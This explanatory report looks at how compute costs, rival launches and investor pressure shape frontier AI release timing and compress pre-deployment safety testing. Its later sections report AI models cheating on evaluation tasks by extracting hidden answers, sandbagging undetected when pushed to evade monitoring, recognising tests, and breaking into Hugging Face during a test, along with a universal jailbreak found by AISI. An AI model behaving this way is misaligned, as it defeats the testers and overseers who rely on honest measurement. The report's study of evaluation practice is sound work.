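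A four-week delay barely affects a schedule of that kind. The danger for Anthropic is a year or more without growth while new capacity keeps arriving. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for 12 months, and partner fees and marketing took the same share as before, Anthropic would have about $55 billion to meet the $69.8 billion bill, leaving it about $15 billion short before paying salaries. It could cover that from savings, but the gap would widen in later years. Compute commitments are therefore a stronger argument against a long pause, or against pacing that cuts growth for years, than against a few more weeks of testing.

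The cost of a delay also depends on the terms of the contracts. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, the merged company's AI business, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. At full delivery that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, so it is the largest bill Anthropic could drop fairly quickly. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, charges only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic also leases Google-designed chips from Broadcom for about $161 billion in rent, and it can end those leases only if there is a default.

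### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments between $417 billion and almost $900 billion. The totals come from different versions of the filing and include different contracts.

The $417 billion in TechCentral.ie's report is the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to pay for chips and servers under deals made since late 2025. It excludes contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. The figure is probably the sum of the minimum payments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's figures for those four companies add up to $431 billion, but the total falls to $417 billion if its $44.9 billion for Microsoft is replaced with the $31 billion in earlier press reports.

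The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion comes from Anthropic's draft prospectus and covers cloud agreements over seven to ten years. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft, and $86 billion for two small cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These total $338 billion, and the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, could account for most of the rest. Asianet Newsable describes the whole $450 billion as noncancelable, but the Journal, as quoted by thezvi, says "the bulk" is, which fits better with Anthropic's right to leave SpaceXAI.

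Adding the Broadcom leases takes the total past $600 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) then adds as much as $150 billion for deals still under negotiation, for a total of about $750 billion. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal named in the public filing, including estimates and maximum amounts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that The New York Times also arrived at $807 billion. Most of the increase from $750 billion comes from larger amounts for Microsoft and Google and an order of more than $20 billion for AMD chips.

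In September, Reuters used another basis and reported planned spending of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic would owe whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That share is about $414 billion, close to the $417 billion of firm minimums.

Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, in the amended filing of 2 November. The total includes short-term commitments, leases that have not yet begun and agreements signed after 30 September, with some payments running to 2045. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts the part due before the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion. This is close to the Journal's $450 billion, but it covers all kinds of commitment over about four years, while the Journal counted only cloud contracts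 over a longer period.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | TechCentral.ie | Firm minimums for chips and servers |
| About $450bn | The Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements, without the Broadcom leases |
| At least $518bn | Reuters | Planned spending over a decade, from an earlier draft |
| Over $600bn | Asianet Newsable | Cloud agreements and Broadcom leases |
| About $750bn | NDTV Profit | The same, plus deals under negotiation |
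| $782bn–$807bn | Tom's Hardware | All deals named in the October filing, some at their maximum |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic | All purchase commitments and leases, to 2045 |

The $69.8 billion due within a year is more useful than any of these totals for deciding whether to delay a model. Anthropic won't owe most of the $895.4 billion until long after a one-month delay has stopped mattering to customers.

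### What makes a delay cheaper

Anthropic's $131.7 billion in reserves makes a loss easier to absorb. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more at the end of June 2026, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its savings in six months. If a rival kept half the customers it took, the $2.2 billion loss in the example would be less than 2% of those reserves. But a company that can afford a loss may still want to avoid it, so large reserves reduce the pressure to release a model but don't eliminate it.

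Large customers may also be slow to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from June, argues that businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their software and compliance systems that a competing model can't easily replace it. The note estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. If so, the second row of the table is closer to the truth than the third, and even its 10% may be too high.

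This is an analyst's judgement, and there is evidence against it. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, describes the same switching in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, and says Anthropic needs customers to choose one company and stay.

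Figures from Vercel, a service that passes software developers' requests to different models, help explain why both views seem plausible. Open models processed 13% of the text on the service in April and more than half in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. A lot of work can move to other models within months while the customers who pay most stay. Vercel's users can switch models unusually easily, so a bank or hospital would probably switch more slowly.

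A shortage of compute also lowers the cost of limiting access to a new model. When customers already want more than Anthropic can supply, a broad launch mostly changes which model runs on the same chips, and the old model still brings in revenue if the new one is held back. Limiting access could even save Anthropic money on extra capacity. In the third quarter, the company used $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, and named this as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

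A compute shortage does less to reduce the cost of a delay if the new model is more efficient. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a combination of a lower price and better efficiency. To the extent that the saving comes from efficiency, each chip can serve more customers with the new model, so a delay wastes scarce capacity. The shortage's effect on the cost of a delay may also fade in 2027, as Anthropic receives much of the compute it has ordered.

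A developer can reduce the loss further by restricting only the riskiest version. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 widely, while Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with different safeguards, is available only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The company keeps most of the market while limiting access to the dangerous functions, but this works only if the public version's safeguards are good enough.

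Anthropic already accepts or risks losses of similar size for other reasons. It estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is more than the loss in the example when a rival's new customers soon leave. It also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue over nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Removing all of them would cost about as much as a four-week delay in which a rival keeps half the spending it wins.

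### The government-imposed delays of mid-2026

The US government's restrictions on new models in mid-2026 come close to a natural experiment, because the companies did not choose when to stop selling. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, including Claude Fable 5. Both were still unavailable when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared later that month. Anthropic was selling Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, by September. The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Ball wrote his post during this dispute.

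Anthropic's revenue kept growing even though it lost access to its best models for at least part of the summer. It took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which included the first 19 days of the suspension, and $16.96 billion in the third. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put its run rate above $65 billion, compared with annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion.

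Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but the suspension is only one possible cause. Thezvi points to customers' dislike of several Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip. Price cuts also lowered revenue. If the suspension had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter sales, or roughly $900 million, revenue would have grown by about 54% without it instead of 47%. Any of the other causes could have produced a difference of that size, so quarterly totals rule out a catastrophic loss but not one as large as those in the example.

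OpenAI's results are even harder to interpret. In the week ending 18 August, Luna, a version of GPT-5.6, ranked third by amount of text processed on OpenRouter, another service that offers a choice of models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The government's restrictions had evidently not kept customers away for long, but OpenAI had also cut its prices steeply, and the ranking does not measure spending.

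A voluntary delay could cost more or less than these government orders did. Anthropic had to withdraw models already on sale, which disrupts customers more than delaying a launch they have not yet planned around. But customers could blame the government, and its action against OpenAI may have left them with fewer new models to switch to. Delay costs a company less when its rivals wait too. If the two restrictions overlapped, Anthropic was closer to that situation than a company that chooses to delay while its competitors keep releasing models.

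## How one company's release changes another's timetable

A delay hurts a developer most when a rival launches in the meantime, so developers have good reason to watch one another's releases. Journalists often describe a new model as a response to the one before it. The four best-known cases date from 2022 to 2026, but the evidence that one release changed the date of the next is much stronger in some than in others.

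| Rival's release | Release that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Microsoft's Bing chat, 7 February 2023 | 69 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google's Bard, 21 March 2023 | 111 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | 19 |

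### ChatGPT, Bing chat and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot, and it gained more than 100 million users in about two months. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let only small groups of outsiders try it. Microsoft was closer to a launch, having tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine since late 2020, and by late 2022 it was trying a version built on an early form of GPT-4.

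In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks after announcing it.

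There is good evidence that Google reacted to ChatGPT's release, since it reassigned staff within weeks. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft, whose product was already in testing. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, so ChatGPT's success was more an opportunity than a threat. Microsoft may still have launched its chatbot earlier than it would have otherwise. Ten days after the launch, it had to limit conversations to five exchanges because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users.

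### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's promise

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 was much cheaper than OpenAI's o1, which worked the same way. A week later Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for what it cost and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward.

OpenAI's next release, a small reasoning model called o3-mini, came out on schedule. OpenAI had said in December that it would release o3-mini around the end of January, and on 17 January, three days before R1, Altman repeated that it was about two weeks away. OpenAI had expected to release the larger o3 shortly afterwards. According to Epoch AI's table of models, o3 came out on 16 April, 117 days after OpenAI first presented it.

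OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, himself linked another company's release to OpenAI's timetable, but of the two models he had already announced, one came out on time and the other came out late. OpenAI may have brought forward other products, but it never published a timetable that would show which. Altman's post is better evidence of what he wanted customers and investors to expect than of a change in release dates.

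R1 caused this alarm even though it was not the most capable model. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models omits it, going directly from o1 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March 2025. R1 threatened OpenAI's prices, and a developer can respond to that by cutting prices as well as by releasing models sooner.

### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff, which The Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that employees could improve ChatGPT, and said a new reasoning model would come out the following week. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but chose an earlier date because of the competition. The Journal reported that some employees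 had asked for more time to improve the model.

OpenAI disputed part of this. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, told reporters at the launch that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the alarm was not the reason for releasing it that week. Both accounts could be largely true, since OpenAI must have begun the model long before Gemini 3 came out but could still have moved the launch by a week or two.

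OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, which fits a hurried launch. The other gaps between general models in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, were 98, 84 and 49 days, according to Epoch AI's table. The short gap could have other causes, such as GPT-5.1 being late.

This is the best-documented of the four cases, with a reported earlier date, an internal message and accounts from staff. It also shows that a rival's release can delay some products. OpenAI sped up its model by taking people off advertising and assistants, which would have brought in new revenue.

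### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Sixteen days after OpenAI released Astra, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before Anthropic's own share listing, according to three sources (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic declined to comment. It released Opus 5.5 three days after the report.

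The report doesn't say when Anthropic had previously planned to release the model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra brought Opus 5.5 forward, or by how much. Nineteen days is almost certainly too short to train, test and launch a frontier model from scratch, so Astra is very unlikely to be the reason Anthropic built Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as the company's first release since its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. It adds that outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested the model before release. Anthropic could have completed these tests and still chosen the launch date with a rival in mind.

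Anthropic also competed on price. It charged customers $4 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) they sent and $20 per million they received. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the model outperformed and undercut Anthropic's own flagship, Fable 5.1, which was only a few weeks old. A company with no rival close behind would have little reason to undercut its best product so soon.

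OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Riley's (2026) headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, presents them as a response. OpenAI must have built the models before that day, so Anthropic's release could at most have affected when OpenAI released them. Sol cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*.

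### What customers spent after Astra

Reuters' sources said that Astra's reception among businesses worried some investors. Reuters cited data from Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, showing that Astra took about 13% of the business AI spending Ramp tracked, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. It also cited data from OpenRouter, a model-switching service, whose users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in one September week, for the first time in more than two and a half years.

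The Ramp comparison makes Anthropic look weaker than it was, because most of its money comes from other models than Fable. In the month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. OpenAI's flagship was already ahead in July, before Astra, when Fable 5 brought in about three quarters as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Fable brought in about 62% as much as Astra, so the gap had widened, if the two samples are comparable.

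Ramp also publishes the share of its business customers that pay each developer. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on this measure in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported. In September, the month of Astra's release, Anthropic's share rose by 0.25 percentage points to 43.8% and OpenAI's by 1.12 points to 40.6%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, so Anthropic's lead shrank from about 4.1 points to 3.2. The measure leaves out how much each business spends, and 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on the two developers, so it can miss a large shift in spending. Ramp's customers are also mostly American.

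Opus 5.5 did not visibly reverse the trend. In October, the first full month after its release, spending on tokens rose by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). But the average price of a token fell by 21% that month, so customers were probably using both companies' models much more. Anthropic would receive less money for the same work once customers moved to its cheaper model, even if none left.

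These figures suggest that businesses respond within weeks when a rival of their AI supplier releases a model, but few abandon that supplier. They also show that having the best model is not enough to win sales. In July, Ramp called Fable 5 the most capable model on the market, but most businesses still bought something cheaper.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by mid-2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

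A four-week delay would therefore use up more than half of a typical lead. This makes the fear of being overtaken realistic, but it doesn't mean that a late model loses half its revenue. Customers keep buying models that are close to the best, and a model can keep earning revenue for months after it loses the lead.

The count of 17 also overstates how often one company overtook another. It is a count by model, and developers sometimes overtake their own models, as when OpenAI's o3-pro followed its o3 on Epoch AI's list of record-setters. Many of the margins are also very small. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI hurried out in December 2025, scored 153.75, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.43. Each score has an uncertainty range of about nine points, so the two models were level by this measure.

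### Why closely spaced releases do not prove a reaction

When several companies release models every few weeks, many releases will closely follow a rival's by chance. Epoch AI's table lists five Anthropic models released between 5 February and 9 June 2026. For a randomly chosen day in that period, there was a 50% chance that Anthropic's next model came out within 19 days. The 19-day gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is therefore little evidence that Astra's release affected the timing of Opus 5.5.

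Some competing models are released too close together for either to have been developed in response to the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. Either company might still have moved its launch by a few hours or days after hearing of the other's plans.

Releases can also cluster because companies face the same deadlines. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that both companies released new flagship models and filed confidentially for share listings in one fortnight around the start of June 2026. Each may have wanted a strong model on sale before investors looked at its accounts. Releases could also cluster when new chips reach several developers at once or a technique spreads quickly.

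To show that a company changed its launch date in response to a rival's release, an outsider would need to know the date it had planned beforehand. A dated launch plan would be the best evidence. Internal messages can show that managers moved the date and why, and employees can describe what they were told, though people who leak to journalists may have their own motives. Public statements are weaker evidence because executives sometimes want to appear quick to respond and sometimes unhurried. At OpenAI, for example, Sam Altman promised to move quickly after DeepSeek released R1, while Fidji Simo denied that the company was rushing after Google released Gemini 3.

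Even knowing a developer's original planned release date would only partly show how competition affected its timetable. A developer that expects strong rivals may set an early date from the start and keep to it. Competition would then have shortened the timetable without any change in the date for a journalist to discover.

### An experiment on racing

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can record every choice and what each player knew. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, half were women, and 44% were from South Africa.

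Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

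The game lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had made the most progress won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After each round, each player saw the other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The risk applied only to a player who won or tied. It equalled the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60% maximum had a 40% chance of losing everything earned in the game. The loser faced no risk at all. The paper's formulas give these average earnings for players who never change their choice:

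| Average earnings, in units | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe player against a Safe one | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe player against an Unsafe one | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both choose Safe. But if a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who sticks to one choice earns more by also choosing Unsafe, even when the risk is 90%.

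The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a 90% maximum than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices, but it did not. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference.

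The paper's main findings come from an exploratory search for patterns after its predictions had failed. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the type of analysis registered in advance, the effect was smaller, about 1.3 times, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

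The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has less support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The data are consistent with the idea that people take risks to catch up, but are too weak to establish it.

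### How far the game applies to companies

The copying result matches what people say about developers, and it doesn't require either player to enjoy risk. But every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition itself adds to unsafe behaviour.

Developers also face different kinds of stakes from the participants, who played for about 20 minutes for a few pounds against one stranger they would never meet again. A developer has several rivals, a reputation, employees who may object, and regulators. The game labels each choice Safe or Unsafe and shows the rival's risk to the percentage point, whereas developers often disagree about whether a model is safe and know little about a rival's testing.

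The comparison is weakest in its treatment of risk. In the game, only a winner can suffer the setback, so a player can escape it by finishing second. An accident with a frontier model could harm people who had no part in the race, and it could also hurt rivals if governments responded by restricting every developer. The game also assumes that greater speed brings greater risk, but a developer can release earlier without testing less, by hiring more testers or launching a finished model a week sooner. The four release dates don't show how often developers save time by cutting tests.

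### Where investment enters

Without outside capital, Google would have faced far fewer rivals in frontier AI. In April 2026, the best standard models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were within about four points of one another in Epoch AI's table, from GPT-5.5 at 158.6 to Meta's Muse Spark at 154.6. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is less than four months of progress. The closer the companies are, the more likely it is that one will release a model while another delays.

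Investment can also turn customers into rivals. Meta has been among Anthropic's largest customers, but it wants to use fewer of Anthropic's models as it builds its own, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

A model's rank is one of the few signs of a developer's prospects that investors can see between financial reports. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake. A private company has no daily share price, so the effect of losing its lead appears when it next raises money. Anthropic was private in September 2026, when some prospective buyers of its shares told Reuters that Astra had made them reconsider whether it was still the leading supplier to businesses. Releasing a strong new model before its listing could reassure them more effectively than a promise.

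Other investors saw less reason to hurry. They told Reuters that Anthropic's lead among large companies was too big for Astra to threaten soon, and many expected first place to keep changing hands with each generation of models. An investor who believes that should not pay much less for a company because a rival has overtaken it for a few weeks. Rising interest rates had also made investors more eager for early profits, and people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said it was weighing spending on new models against profitability. Such pressure could lead a developer to release fewer models.

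Two months after Astra's release, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had offered two days earlier. Either buyers had never cared much about Anthropic losing its lead, or Opus 5.5 had reassured them.

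## What happens to safety testing when time is short

A developer that brings a launch forward has to save the time somewhere, and pre-deployment testing is one of the last steps before release. Since 2025, some testers have complained that they get days with a new model where they once had weeks or months. How much this matters depends on which tests a developer can speed up by spending more.

### What testers do and what they can't hurry

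Testers mostly give a model questions or staged situations and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some also examine the developer's safety procedures. Money speeds up much of this work because a company with enough chips can test many copies of a model at once and use another model to grade the answers.

Outside testers find it harder to speed up repeated runs. In a hypothetical case, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs needs about 3,000 runs, which takes 15 days at a limit of 200 runs a day. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap.

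Some faults also take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives examples involving models that work on long tasks, keep memories or operate in swarms. The post proposes a legal minimum of 10 days' testing, possibly rising to 90, before a developer uses a new version internally.

Repairs lengthen testing because fixing one weakness can create another, so testers have to check the model again. If the launch date is already set, the last repairs get the least checking.

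### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its newest models from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources described the tests as less thorough as well as shorter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a comparison between six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times report.

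City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester who called the change reckless. Another, who had worked on GPT-4, recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A one-week test might have missed them.

The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. In a fine-tuning test, testers give a model extra training in a dangerous subject, such as virology, to see how much the model could help a determined criminal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, instead of the version it released.

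OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no standard method for fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reports that OpenAI also said it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

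The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss. Testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4 and could reuse them for o3. Some of GPT-4's six months may also have overlapped with public use, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on the model for five weeks before OpenAI released it. OpenAI presented o3 almost four months before releasing it, so testers may have been short of time because they received a nearly finished version late.

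Automation can shorten a long list of questions, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left newer models out of the fine-tuning tests. METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, also said publicly that it had relatively little time, as reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected the model to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. A rushed test of abilities therefore tends to make a model look less dangerous than it is.

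### What outside testers could establish in 2026

Testers continued to complain in 2026, with some telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. Some outside reviewers have had no access before release, while others have had more than 20 working days. Neither METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of days testers had, so the evidence that testing time is shrinking still comes mainly from what testers tell journalists. The published reports give more detail about which version testers received and which questions remained unsettled.

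For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and another without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

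| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI supplied. More time would have let METR repair some tasks and rerun others, but would not have stopped the model from cheating. METR published on 26 June, the day OpenAI gave Sol to its first "trusted partners", according to R&D World, so outsiders had no time to consider the results before the launch.

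In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI made a late change to its safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. AISI was unable to check the final version properly, and OpenAI released the model without that check. The article doesn't explain why AISI was unable to do so, so a shortage of time is only one possible reason.

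Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers often received the final version of a model only shortly before release, too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer uses it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Testing an early version leaves time for repairs, but the results may not apply to the model customers get, so testers need access at both stages. OpenAI took a step toward such access in November by signing agreements with four embedded assessors (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

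Models are also becoming better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, says that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Testers therefore need more time to reach the same confidence, and a testing period of the same length leaves them less sure of their results.

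Developers could afford to help pay for better safety tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder hacking test he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred of them would cost $5 million to $10 million, which is a lot for a small testing company but only about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in half a year. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed short tests and limited access on the fact that the arrangement is voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they examine.

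### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new version for dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

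The new version also covers the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities, the two levels at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, without comparable protection. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.
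- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that if criminals can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding it and loses customers. But this lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If one company releases a hacking model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with safeguards only slightly better than that company's. A second weak system may also add more risk than OpenAI expects, for example by being cheaper or easier to use.

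Like OpenAI, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards in similar circumstances under its safety policy of October 2024, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Google's framework of February 2025 described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause on lowering safeguards, and METR still cited that version in its June 2026 report on Sol. The clause doesn't cover the length of testing, but it gives OpenAI a published reason to match a rival's launch instead of waiting for stronger safeguards. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, it reported adding safeguards rather than lowering them.

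### Restricted and staged releases

Developers have also limited access to strong models when competition was intense. The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only about 50 partners could use at first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month, although AISI found it about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse, according to Transformer. GPT-5.5 had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests, and only vetted users could get past some of those refusals.

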